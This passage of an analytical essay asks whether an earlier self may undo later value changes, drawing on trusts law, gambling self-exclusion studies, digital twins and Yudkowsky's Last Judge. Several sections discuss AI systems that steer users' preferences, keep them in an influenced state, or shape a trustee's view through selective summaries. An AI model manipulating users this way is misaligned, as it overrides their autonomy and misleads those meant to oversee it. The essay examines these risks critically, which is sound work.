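| Real-time reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | −100 + 10 + 10 = −80 | No |
| Final reward | 300 | 30 | No |
| Natural shifts reward | −300 | 30 | Yes |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob selected | −300 | 30 | Yes |
| Privileged reward, influenced Bob selected | 300 | −300 | No |

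Initial reward resembles the view that the earlier self keeps its authority. Real-time reward gives Bob no veto, although it resembles the view that the present self may always refuse. His objection counts as −100, which later rewards can outweigh. If natural Bob rated doing nothing at 500, reversion would earn −100 + 500 + 500 = 900, and the system would revert him while he protested. Myopic reward, as Carroll and colleagues call it, comes closest to a veto. The system looks only one step ahead and uses the person's present judgement, so it would leave Bob as he is for as long as he objects. It would also serve people clickbait, which pleases them at once and disappoints them later.

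The objectives that do revert Bob depend on when the record of his values begins. If Bob already believed the theories when the system first learned his values, initial reward makes influenced Bob the baseline. Continuing is then worth 300 and stopping −300. If Bob recovered by chance, the system would work to make him a believer again, against his wishes at that time. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will repeat his request as long as the system keeps him in the influenced state. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. An arrangement meant to protect Mara from a change for the worse could likewise prevent a change for the better if her values were bad to begin with.

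Optimizing for a person's initial reward may also turn them into someone who objects to it. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to start writing. Living as a poet makes him hate that life, but the system keeps pushing him to continue, even though each step scores −10 under his new values.

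Natural shifts reward depends less on the starting point. If Bob begins as a believer, the objective uses his present judgement for one step and his natural judgement after that, because he would have recovered on his own. By the figures above, the system scores highest by influencing him once more and then stopping, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, although he will object when it stops. But nobody can observe how a real person would have changed without the system. Using this objective also means giving up any improvement that person would not have made alone, which may be the whole reason for having a teacher or a therapist.

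### A rule that every self must accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between the selves. A policy π is acceptable only if every reachable self expects it to be at least as good as the system doing nothing:

*EU*(π; θ) ≥ *EU*(inaction; θ) for every θ in Θ

Here *EU*(π; θ) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, such as teaching that a student would be glad of both before and after the course. Every other objective in the comparison can lead the system to act in a way that some version of the person considers worse than having no system.

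The drawback is that the selves may not agree on any action. Natural Bob rejects any policy that influences him, so inaction is the only policy all the selves accept. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and suggest that if nothing a system can do is unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it.

Whether the rule permits a person to revert depends on what counts as doing nothing. Bob reverts if the system does nothing. Influenced Bob rates this at −100 a step, but he can veto only departures from inaction, so the rule permits it. If his new beliefs would have lasted unless the system removed them, he could have blocked the reversion.

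In Mara's case, the rule would keep her savings where they are, because paying them out is an action and her earlier self objects. It would also stop the company from resetting the adviser, because a reset is an action and her present self objects. These answers are cautious, but they depend a good deal on how Mara arranged things. If she had told the bank to pay out after a year unless somebody intervened, her changed self would have received the money by default. Whoever drafts the arrangement can therefore decide the outcome by choosing the default, even under a rule meant to favour nobody.

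The twin example shows a limit that all of these formulas share. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she does not want the nudges. Once she is energised, she wants them, even for times when she is too tired to welcome them. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, and if the trainer stops, she goes back to the couch. Many people would want the system to revert Bob and to keep encouraging Diana. No objective that uses only the structure of the model can do both, so someone has to add an account of what makes an influence legitimate.

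Mara's instruction is also hard to express in this model because she has a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions score actions and their results, so they can represent a dislike of being changed only indirectly. The researchers suggest using reward functions that score the move from one cognitive state to another. That would represent Mara's fear accurately, but her changed self could have meta-preferences too, and might approve of the move.

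### Later work on changing preferences

Carroll also questioned the use of preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. If they are right, even a perfect record of what both Maras want might miss what matters to them about family.

Preferences are also less steady than they are in the models. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that researchers often ask people for moral judgements in a single session and treat the answers as fixed, though repeated measurement can show whether and how they change. Bob moves cleanly between two states, but Mara might give different answers about her family on a Monday and a Friday. A trigger that relied on one of those answers could revert her because she was in a bad mood that day.

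Some of the later selves' preferences may be impossible to observe. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person deciding how much to spend and save over time as a series of selves with conflicting interests. A later self may wish that the person had saved more in the past, but nobody can change the past, so choices reveal only part of what that self prefers. As a benchmark, the paper assumes that each self is indifferent to what has already happened. This would be a large assumption in Mara's case, because she now disputes, among other things, whether her earlier self should have signed.

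Existing assistants tend not to weigh a user's earlier and later selves against each other. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, and so fail to allow for changes in the user or in society. In effect, such an assistant follows the latest self it can detect, regardless of how that self came about.

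Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model of Carroll and colleagues but ask how a person's values change rather than which self should count. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and argue that interaction with AI systems helps form all four. They want AI developers to govern this influence so that a person's values develop coherently, rest on sound knowledge, have the person's endorsement on reflection, and are shaped within limits on manipulation. They also want the process to leave people with more power over their lives when the future is uncertain.

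This conceptual proposal fits Mara's worry better than a sum of rewards does, because she would mind being steered into indifference more than being argued into it. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. This casts doubt on simply asking Mara, since how the bank puts the question could affect her answer. A person can also meet one of their conditions and fail another. Mara endorses her new view on reflection, but if the adviser chose what she read, that view may rest on poor knowledge, and someone would have to judge which of these facts mattered more.

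## Trustees, waiting periods and shared control

Someone has to apply any rule for choosing between Mara's two outlooks. If Mara applies it, she does so after the change, when she already thinks the change should stand. If the adviser applies it, the system that may have caused the change also decides whether it stands. These conflicts are the main reason for letting somebody else, such as a friend, a bank or a court, trigger the reversion.

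Precommitment does not need the later self's agreement, so it can still work after Mara's values change. A private resolution may be pointless, because once she has changed she has no reason to honour an arrangement that serves values she no longer holds and may be glad to have lost. Penalties are less secure than physical restraint, since a fine deters only people who mind paying it, and someone whose values have changed may not. Still, a change of values rarely reaches everything a person cares about. Money serves almost any aim, so Mara will probably want hers whatever she comes to think of her family.

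In a simple form of escrow, a person gives money to a friend who shares her present values before she does anything that might change her. The friend keeps it for an agreed period. If he judges that she has abandoned the value she was afraid of losing, he gives the money to a charity that promotes that value. Otherwise, he returns the money to her. She can choose the sum according to how much the value matters to her.

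The friend has to be able to tell what Mara really thinks, though, and she has a reason to mislead him. She could visit her uncle every month until she got her money back. Escrow also penalises a change without undoing it. Once the friend has paid the charity, Mara is poorer but still thinks family ties don't matter. Her own trust is better in this respect because it holds the savings rather than forfeiting them.

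Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, have a practical interest in the problem because they hope to do much of that good decades from now. Some of them have proposed ways to guard against "value drift", meaning the loss of the values or motivation behind their plans. Several of these, such as writing letters to one's future self or spending time with people who share one's values, help people remember their original reasons. Others commit people in advance. Donors can pay into a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charity, so that they cannot later spend the money on a bigger house or a fancier wedding. They can also make a public pledge or have an employer deduct donations before their salary arrives.

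Most of these devices don't require anyone to judge whether the donor has changed, so they work the same way whether the donor has become selfish or has found a good reason to spend the money differently. The suggested letter to the future self is more discriminating, because it can list the changes its writer would accept, such as those that come from being better informed. This makes it harder to rationalise other changes later. But the person reading the letter is the one who has drifted, so Mara could give the list to a trustee.

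### What the trustee has to do

Suppose Mara had named her old friend Ruth, who feels as she does about family, to decide when the bank may release the savings and when the company must reset the adviser. Ruth would need to know whether she should be loyal to the values Mara recorded or to Mara's welfare now.

If Mara fell ill and needed her savings for treatment, a trustee loyal only to her record might refuse to pay, because the record is about family and doesn't mention illness. A trustee loyal to her present welfare would pay at once, but might also release the savings whenever Mara would be happier with them, and would have to decide whether to measure her happiness by her new values. A workable mandate could require the trustee to follow the recorded values on the subject they were meant to protect, with an exception for things a person needs whatever their values. Viganò's list of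 health, education, an income and basic rights is a reasonable guide to that exception.

The mandate could also replace Ruth's discretion with a fixed rule, such as keeping the savings locked for three years if Mara has no contact with her close relatives for six months. Like the laboratory test in Denver, this would be easy to check. But it would keep the savings locked if Mara were avoiding a violent brother, and not if she telephoned her mother twice a year just to stay within the rule. Discretion handles both cases better, but it also gives Mara a reason to argue with Ruth every week, which she would have little reason to do if Ruth had no power to agree. One compromise is to have a fixed rule for when a review must begin and let Ruth decide how it ends.

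The first trustee will probably not be willing to serve for the whole of an arrangement that may last forty years. Parfit's Russian relied on his wife alone. If Ruth dies and Mara chooses the replacement, her changed self can appoint an ally. If each trustee chooses the next, the mandate may change a little with every appointment. Mara's earlier self could leave a list of names and ask a court to choose someone if the list runs out.

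Removing a trustee raises the same difficulty. If Mara can dismiss Ruth at will, Mara controls the trigger after all, but if nobody can dismiss Ruth, a dishonest or confused trustee may control the savings for life. It seems best to let a court remove a trustee for stated causes such as fraud, neglect or a conflict of interest, but not for disagreeing with Mara.

The way a trustee is paid can bias their decisions. A trustee who takes an annual fee from the savings earns more by never releasing them, while one whom Mara pays directly has a reason to please the changed self. The earlier self can largely avoid both problems by setting aside money at the start for a fixed fee per review. An unpaid friend may also have a conflict of interest. In the escrow arrangement, a friend who works for the charity should not decide whether it gets the money.

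### When the trustee changes

Mara chose Ruth because they agreed, but Ruth's values can change as well. Beck raised this point about the Russian's wife. The risk is a particular concern with friends, who may change together because they read the same books and move in the same circles. If Ruth also comes to think that family ties don't matter, she will see nothing in Mara that needs correcting. Ruth might instead grow more attached to family and start to treat ordinary quarrels as evidence of corruption.

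If Ruth's own values change, a mandate tied to a written record of Mara's values limits the harm, because Ruth must apply those values rather than her own. She would still have to interpret the record. Every few years she could state whether she is still willing to apply it, and step down if she is not. An institution such as a bank is less likely to change its values, though it may merge, change its policies or neglect a small account.

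The changed self can also win the trustee over. Mara is lucid, likeable and sure of her case, and she can keep talking to Ruth, while her earlier self left only a few signed pages. Ruth may give way because Mara has convinced her, which might be proper, or to keep their friendship. If Ruth wrote down her reasons for each decision, that would help a court or another trustee tell which reason it was.

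Capture by the adviser is harder to notice. Ruth was not present for the year of reflection, so she may ask the adviser to summarize it. A summary that leaves out how the adviser steered Mara would make the change look like the result of careful thought. The adviser might also talk to Ruth directly, and the methods that worked on Mara may work on her. Ruth should have access to the full records, meet Mara without the adviser, and avoid using any other system from the same company to prepare her decision.

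### Whether a beneficiary can end the trust

Even a loyal trustee may have no legal power to hold on to the money. In *Saunders v Vautier*, an English case decided in 1841, a will had left East India stock to trustees. As the Manitoba Law Reform Commission explains, they were to let the income build up for the testator's great-nephew, Daniel Vautier, until he was 25. He asked for everything at 21, and the court held that he was entitled to it. The testator had meant him to have the stock eventually and had only tried to postpone the date. Under the resulting rule, beneficiaries who have full legal capacity and are together entitled to everything in the trust can end it and tell the trustees what to do with the property.

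If Mara's trust is in England and she is its only beneficiary, the rule seems to let her collect her savings however strongly Ruth objects. She never gave the money to anyone else, so she doesn't face the usual difficulty of recovering a gift. Parfit's Russian would have been better protected, because he meant his land to go to the peasants.

Anthony Grant's *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed* criticises the English rule for letting beneficiaries spend the money on "drugs and high-living". Grant contrasts it with the American approach, under which courts will not end a trust if that would conflict with a "material purpose" of its founder. That approach comes from *Claflin v. Claflin*, in which a will postponed payment to a beneficiary. According to LexPlug's student summary of the case, the court reasoned that people may attach restrictions to what they leave, as long as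 these do not offend law or public policy. It also reasoned that the delay was a purpose the trust had not yet achieved, and that it could protect the beneficiary from his own carelessness with money. Most American states now follow the doctrine.

This looks much better for Mara's earlier self, whose material purpose was to keep the savings from someone indifferent to family. But in both cases one person founded the trust and another benefited from it, whereas Mara is both founder and beneficiary. The entry *Claflin-trust principle* in LSD.Law's online legal dictionary describes an exception for a living founder who consents to ending the trust, unless the trust is irrevocable. On that account, Mara could consent as both beneficiary and founder. Ordinary law treats her as one person throughout, so the bank could not seek her earlier self's consent separately. To stop her later self from ending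 the trust, she would have to make it irrevocable at the outset, and a court would still have to decide how far it binds a founder who is also its only beneficiary.

Mara could also add beneficiaries, since the English rule requires everyone with an interest in the property to agree before the trust can be ended. If she gave her young nephew a right to whatever is left when she dies, she could not end the trust alone, and a child cannot agree for himself. This would protect the instruction in either country. But her relatives would then gain from every year the savings stay locked, which would give them a reason to tell Ruth that Mara is not herself.

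Law reformers have considered who should make the decision. The Alberta Law Reform Institute set out four options:

1. Keep the English rule.
2. Adopt the American doctrine.
3. Prohibit early termination in situations that a statute lists.
4. Require a court to approve every early termination.

Alberta and Manitoba have legislation that stops beneficiaries from ending a trust without going to court. Even in England, the law may be less settled than it appears. In *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications*, Wilde asks whether a court has discretion to refuse beneficiaries who meet the conditions, and says his arguments contradict the generally held view.

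Court approval suits a right to revert better than either doctrine does, because Mara could not take her savings on demand, and one purpose she wrote down at thirty would not override every later reason. The judge would have a role like that of the Dutch judge who authorises compulsory care, but would need a different test, because nobody disputes that the circumstances Mara described have arisen.

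### Waiting for release

Gambling self-exclusion is closer to Mara's case than a legacy to a great-nephew is, because the person who wants release also imposed the restriction. Gamblers who fear they have a problem ask casinos or betting companies to turn them away. Many later change their minds and ask to return, and there is no need to doubt their competence when they do.

GAMSTOP runs the national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling in Great Britain, and every licensed operator has had to take part since March 2020. Under the rules in force from May 2026, a gambler chooses an exclusion of six months, one year or five years and cannot leave early. The five-year option can renew itself up to four times. The gambler can turn off renewal only in the last six months of each period, so one choice may bind them for 25 years if they never do so. When a minimum period ends, the exclusion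 stays in place until the gambler asks the service to remove it and then waits at least 24 hours. If they never ask, it lapses after another seven years.

Missouri began with a stricter rule, under which gamblers who joined its casino self-exclusion list in the 1990s did so for life. A separate regulation prohibited removal. If staff found someone on the list in a casino, that person could lose their winnings and be charged with trespassing. The state repealed the ban on removal in March 2012. According to the Missouri Gaming Commission's *About the List of Disassociated Persons*, people can now ask to leave after five years, but only once. Anyone who rejoins stays on the list permanently.

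The commission's chair, Jim Mathewson, said the change was about letting people do what was best for themselves and had nothing to do with bringing more money into casinos, according to Missourinet's *Gaming commission allows opt out of no casino list* (2011). KBIA's *New rule lets people take themselves off casino exclusion list* (2012) reported that on the day the forms became available, about 11,000 of the roughly 16,500 people on the list had been there long enough to apply.

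| Scheme | Minimum wait | If the person does nothing afterwards | How the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMSTOP | Six months, one year or five years | Exclusion lasts up to seven more years | Contacts the service and waits at least 24 hours |
| Missouri casinos, first enrolment | Five years | Exclusion lasts for life | Applies in writing, which may take 60 days or more |
| Missouri casinos, second enrolment | None, since release is impossible | Exclusion lasts for life | Cannot leave |
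| Missouri sports betting | Five years | Exclusion ends | Leaves automatically |
| Ontario casinos | Six or twelve months | Exclusion continues | Applies in writing, waits at least 30 days and attends a meeting |

Release under these schemes depends almost entirely on the passage of time, and none of them requires a finding that the person has recovered. The Missouri Gaming Commission's *Voluntary Exclusions* (2018), the text of the state's regulations, requires applicants for release to accept full responsibility for any harm that follows, but it does not list a clinical assessment. Relying on time avoids the errors a trustee might make in judging someone's state of mind, but it also means that people who have not recovered are released on the same date as those who have.

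Whoever can lift a gambling exclusion does not alone decide whether the person gambles again. The Missouri Gaming Commission's *How Do I Get off the Problem Gamblers List?* warns applicants that each casino may continue to exclude them. GAMSTOP tells operators for seven years that a person was once excluded, and they may refuse that person's business.

Missouri's experience also suggests that a permanent term deters people from binding themselves at all. The Las Vegas Sun's *Voluntary exclusions from casinos up sharply* reports that while the casino ban was still for life, the commission received 20 to 40 calls a week from people who wanted a shorter one. Mara might likewise refuse to sign anything if the only instruction available lasted until her death.

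The permanent second enrolment is harder to defend. Someone who has left the list and asked to rejoin knows more about their own weakness than most first-time applicants, which is a reason to take the request seriously. But they may make it at the worst moment of a relapse, and they can't leave the list again even if they later recover.

### What happens after release

Turner, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers*, followed self-excluded gamblers in Ontario who had asked to return to casinos. Shortly before their exclusion ended, 235 people answered a first survey, and about half of them answered again six or twelve months later. On an index of gambling problems where a score of 8 or more counts as severe, the average among those the researchers could follow was 10.5 before exclusion, 5.6 during it and 7.1 a year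 after it ended. The proportion with severe problems fell from 66% before exclusion to 39% a year after it ended.

These figures suggest that release is risky but not disastrous. After release, most of the gamblers did better than before they excluded themselves, though worse than during the exclusion. Some of the improvement may come from the decision to seek help rather than the ban. Ontario also introduced a compulsory online tutorial of 20 to 30 minutes about odds, staying in control and where to find help, but it had no significant effect on gambling problems. The study could have missed a small effect, but a brief lesson seems a weak safeguard.

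Neither the gamblers' confidence nor their record was a good guide to how they would do after release. When they applied for release, they rated their control over their gambling at about 68 out of 100, and this rating had little to do with how serious their problems had been. Six months later the average had dropped to the mid-fifties, and by then people who felt more in control tended to have fewer problems. Problem scores before and during exclusion explained only about 15% and 13% of the variation in scores a year after release. If these results carry over to other changes, a trustee such as Ruth should give little weight to Mara's confidence on the day Mara asks for her savings, and should be cautious about her own forecasts too.

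The length of the wait may matter more. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) examined the accounts of 3,203 British players at one online casino. Of those who excluded themselves for up to 38 days, 75.3% came back, half of them within about a week of the exclusion ending. Of those who excluded themselves for 90 days to a year, 0.9% came back. The players who returned after a short break bet about as much as similar players who had taken no break.

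The players chose their own terms, so the contrast may arise partly because those who chose long ones were more determined to stop. Players could also have moved to another casino, and the study followed some of them for little more than a month after their exclusion ended. Wider reviews are cautious for similar reasons. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* finds that excluded gamblers generally report benefits, but some reviews it covers conclude that changes in their gambling do not last once they return.

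*One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010) surveyed 113 people four to ten years after they had joined Missouri's self-exclusion list, when exclusion was still for life. Most had good experiences with exclusion and had reduced their gambling. But *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an exclusion programme covering several venues in which about a third of participants still gambled at a venue that was supposed to exclude them.

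People may also recover without any ban. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* found that heavy gamblers who had not excluded themselves also gambled less over time. A restriction may therefore outlast the danger it was meant for, which is a reason for an expiry date. But in interviews for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, people who had used Sweden's national scheme wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again after exclusion ends. An arrangement could meet both concerns by allowing release after a fixed term, but only on request and after a further wait.

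A waiting period can expose a passing mood. A month would show whether Mara wants the savings only because of last week's quarrel with her mother. But a wait can't by itself expose a lasting change that someone else produced, since a thoroughly manipulated person may still want the same thing five years later. If the adviser keeps choosing what she reads during the wait, it also has more time to entrench the change. The waiting period would therefore have to include a break from the adviser, or a switch to one from another company, and access to people and arguments she had not been hearing.

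How long a trustee's power lasts should also depend on what the trustee controls. A long term is easier to accept for Mara's savings than for her adviser, which helps run her life. The trustee's power over the adviser should expire early unless Mara renews it while free of the adviser's influence.

### One holder or two

Mara could appoint a second trustee to reduce the risk that Ruth makes a mistake. Whether this helps depends on whether both trustees must agree or either can act alone.

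Suppose that 100 people have arrangements like hers and the values of all 100 change. In 20 cases the change is corrupt, produced by something such as manipulation, and in the other 80 it is sound. These numbers are invented, and how a trustee should tell the two kinds of change apart is a separate question. Each trigger holder orders reversion in 80% of the corrupt cases and mistakenly in 10% of the sound ones. One holder therefore orders 20 × 0.8 = 16 correct reversions and 80 × 0.1 = 8 mistaken ones, so a third of the reversions are mistakes even though the holder is usually right.

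If two holders judge independently and both must agree, they make 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 right reversions and 80 × 0.1² = 0.8 wrong ones. If either can act alone, they make 20 × (1 − 0.2²) = 19.2 right reversions, because a corrupt change survives only when both miss it, and 80 × (1 − 0.9²) = 15.2 wrong ones.

| Who can order a reversion | Corrupt changes reverted | Corrupt changes left alone | Sound changes reverted |
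|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Two independent holders, if both agree | 12.8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Either of two independent holders | 19.2 | 0.8 | 15.2 |

The best rule depends on how the harms of the two mistakes compare. Let *c* be the harm of a wrong reversion, counting the harm of leaving a corrupt change in place as 1. The total harm is 4 + 8*c* with one holder, 7.2 + 0.8*c* if both must agree and 0.8 + 15.2*c* if either may act. All three totals are equal when *c* is 4/9. Requiring agreement does the least harm when *c* is higher, and letting either holder act does the least harm when it is lower. A single holder is never better than both alternatives, although a second holder costs money and takes time.

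This supports different rules for different powers, because a mistaken restraint is easier to correct than a mistaken alteration. Either holder alone might be allowed to freeze the savings for three months, but resetting the adviser for years or altering Mara's mind should require at least both holders. Adding more trustees would not justify altering a competent person against her will.

Giving one of the two votes to the changed Mara would usually defeat the purpose, because in the corrupt cases that matter most, she approves of the change and would never agree to undo it.

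The figures also depend on how common corruption is. If only 5 of the 100 changes were corrupt, one holder with the same accuracy would make 4 right reversions and 9.5 wrong ones. Two holders who both had to agree would make 3.2 right reversions and 0.95 wrong ones. So a cautious rule is more useful where most people change their minds for good reasons.

All of this assumes that the two holders judge independently. If both ask the same AI adviser to assess each person, and both accept its answer in a share *s* of cases, they act like one holder in those cases. Assuming that the adviser is as accurate as they are, a rule requiring agreement then gives 12.8 + 3.2*s* right reversions and 0.8 + 7.2*s* wrong ones. If they defer to it half the time, that is 14.4 right and 4.4 wrong, more than five times as many wrong reversions as independent holders would make. If they always defer, it is 16 and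 8, the same as one holder. Both would still sign, which might make the decision look more reliable than it was.

The adviser's mistakes may also favour changes that it caused. Suppose it caused 10 of the 20 corrupt changes and describes them so favourably that each holder treats them like sound ones, reverting only 10%. Even if the holders otherwise judge independently, a rule requiring both to agree now catches 10 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.1² = 6.5 corrupt changes instead of 12.8. Of the ten that the adviser caused, the rule catches an average of 0.1. Adding a third holder who read the same summaries would lower that figure if all three had to agree, so the first step would be to change where the holders get their information.

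## Preserved earlier selves as holders of a veto

Like any trustee, Ruth has to work out what Mara would have wanted on the day she signed, and other people can influence her answer. Mara could try to avoid this by preserving her earlier self in some form and giving that self the veto.

The simplest form of a preserved earlier self is a record, such as a letter, a video or the signed instruction itself. A predictive model is a computer program that uses what Mara wrote and did before the year began to produce answers she never gave. A hypothetical copy could also think about a new question as she would have, ask for more information and change its mind.

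People already use records, such as Jessica's note that her thinking had recovered, which seems to have helped the clinicians who read it. Researchers and companies are building predictive models of particular people, with mixed results. Nobody can make a copy of a person that can deliberate, and the idea comes mostly from thought experiments about very advanced AI.

The great advantage of a record is that argument cannot change it. But it covers only what its writer foresaw, and rereading Mara's instruction will not show which ways of changing her mind she would have objected to. A model or copy of her earlier self might provide an answer, but that answer would depend on who made the model or copy and what information they used.

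### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors face a similar gap when a patient cannot communicate and has left no directive, and they usually ask a relative. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which relatives predicted patients' choices only slightly better than chance when it was unclear which treatment was medically best. Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed surveying the public about treatment choices and predicting a patient's choice from facts such as age and gender. Critics objected that such a prediction rests on facts about other people.

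Earp and colleagues would instead fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further, on text from the patient: emails, blog posts, medical records, answers to questionnaires, or choices in specially designed experiments. Developers could give medical answers more weight by training the model on them more times. The fine-tuned model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how sure they would be.

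Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model of S might indicate that she would want this, even if most women like her would not.

In 2024 Earp and colleagues knew of no one who had built or tested such a system. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to their critics, still describes the predictor as something that might be built. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* disputes the design and proposes a different AI-based method.

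Mara can still say what she wants, unlike the patients the predictor is for, and this affects which data a model of her should use. Earp and colleagues would honour a patient's request to leave out old social media posts that no longer reflect who they are. Mara's model needs to leave out everything she wrote after she signed. If it were also trained on her later messages, it would gradually come to predict the changed Mara's wishes and would no longer output an objection.

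Some critics say a machine cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it cannot appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that a relative may correctly report what a patient wanted without understanding why, and nobody thinks this disrespectful. The reply is convincing when the patient had already formed the wish, but less so for Mara, because a veto holder would have to assess reasons she had not yet heard when she signed.

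Earp and colleagues also warn that language models can produce confident-sounding text whether or not the evidence supports it. Ruth might read a fluent paragraph in Mara's style and believe it came from Mara, when it was only a guess at what Mara would say.

### The accuracy of digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person. Early results were encouraging. Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and scored each twin by dividing its accuracy by the rate at which the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 69% of them scores about 0.86. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews and surveys scored 0.86 on a general social survey, against 0.74 for models given only demographic facts. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality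 test and 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. Its digital twins correctly predicted about 72% of the answers held back from them, which is 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers examined.

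Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy, fairness and hiring, and 1,784 people took part. Each person's twin answered the same questions. The team registered its 164 outcomes and main measures in advance.

One measure was accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. The other was the correlation between the twins' and humans' answers to the same question, which shows whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

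| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with a language model answering | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model was therefore barely more accurate with hundreds of personal answers than with only facts such as age, religion and income, and the difference was not statistically significant. The correlation did improve, but only to 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

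Accuracy can be high without any knowledge of the individual. If everyone answers 4, 5 or 6 on the seven-point scale, a model that always answers 5 is never wrong by more than one point. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models predicted similar scores for everyone. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only for some traits. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

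### From survey answers to a veto

Even a much better survey score would be weak evidence that a model should hold Mara's veto. The researchers could check a twin's answer by asking the person, but nobody can ask the Mara of a year ago what she thinks of the reasons that changed her mind.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for a safeguard that matters mainly in unusual cases. If 80 people in 100 would approve of what they had become and 20 would object, a model that predicted approval for everyone would be 80% accurate but would never issue a veto.

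Peng and colleagues list stereotyping among the ways twins distort people. A model with little data about Mara might repeat what women of her age and background usually say about family. If most of them say that family matters, the model would object to her new view. The bank might mistake this for loyalty to her earlier self, even though the model would raise the same objection for a similar woman who had never cared about her relatives.

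A more relevant test would use changes that people have already been through. A researcher could build a model from what someone wrote before leaving a church, give it the person's later reasons for leaving, and compare its verdict with letters or diaries from when the person first heard those reasons. Until models do well on tests like this, a model's objection might reasonably prompt Ruth to start a review, but it should not decide the outcome.

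### The last judge

A copy that could deliberate would not need to rely on patterns in old answers. Proposals for such copies come from research on value extrapolation, which tries to determine what people would value if they knew more and had reflected more.

Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the risks of AI, begins *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agreed.

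The system might work as its programmers designed it and still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome first, or appointing a "Last Judge" to do so. The judge would be tolerant and broad-minded, and would answer only yes or no.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about such a veto, and asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even many abolitionists might have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought that any good future would contain something to horrify people now. But he also thought it risky to start the system without anyone checking, and he left open whether a last judge would be necessary.

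Yudkowsky would let the programmers or a judge refuse to go ahead, but not adjust the result to suit themselves. In his terms, off switches were allowed and steering wheels were forbidden. Repeated refusals, however, can become a way of steering. He would let the programmers try perhaps three designs, which gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to do that. Similarly, if Mara's earlier self could veto any number of proposed versions of her, it could keep refusing until it got the Mara it wanted.

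The essay also includes warnings in the other direction, from future selves to present ones. Yudkowsky suggested that it should be fairly easy for people's predicted future selves to stop them from doing something they would regret, but much harder to make them do something they could not yet understand. Before finishing the essay, he decided that such rules belonged in a possible later arrangement, not in the system's starting design.

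A preserved earlier self acts later than the last judge. The judge decides before anyone starts the system, and Yudkowsky says that a refusal at that stage leaves humanity no worse off. By the time the bank consults Mara's earlier self, the changed Mara already exists and has something to lose. Yudkowsky's advice on helping another person favours the changed Mara. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks that settles the matter.

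*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* also objects that adding a judge does not remove the need to work out what the AI should aim at. Similarly, giving Mara's earlier self the veto does not settle what would count as a good reason for using it.

### How long a copy should think

Indirect normativity is the idea of defining a goal by the result of reflection instead of listing what matters. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version, in which the value of a possible world *w* to a person is

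*U*(*w*) = how good they would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

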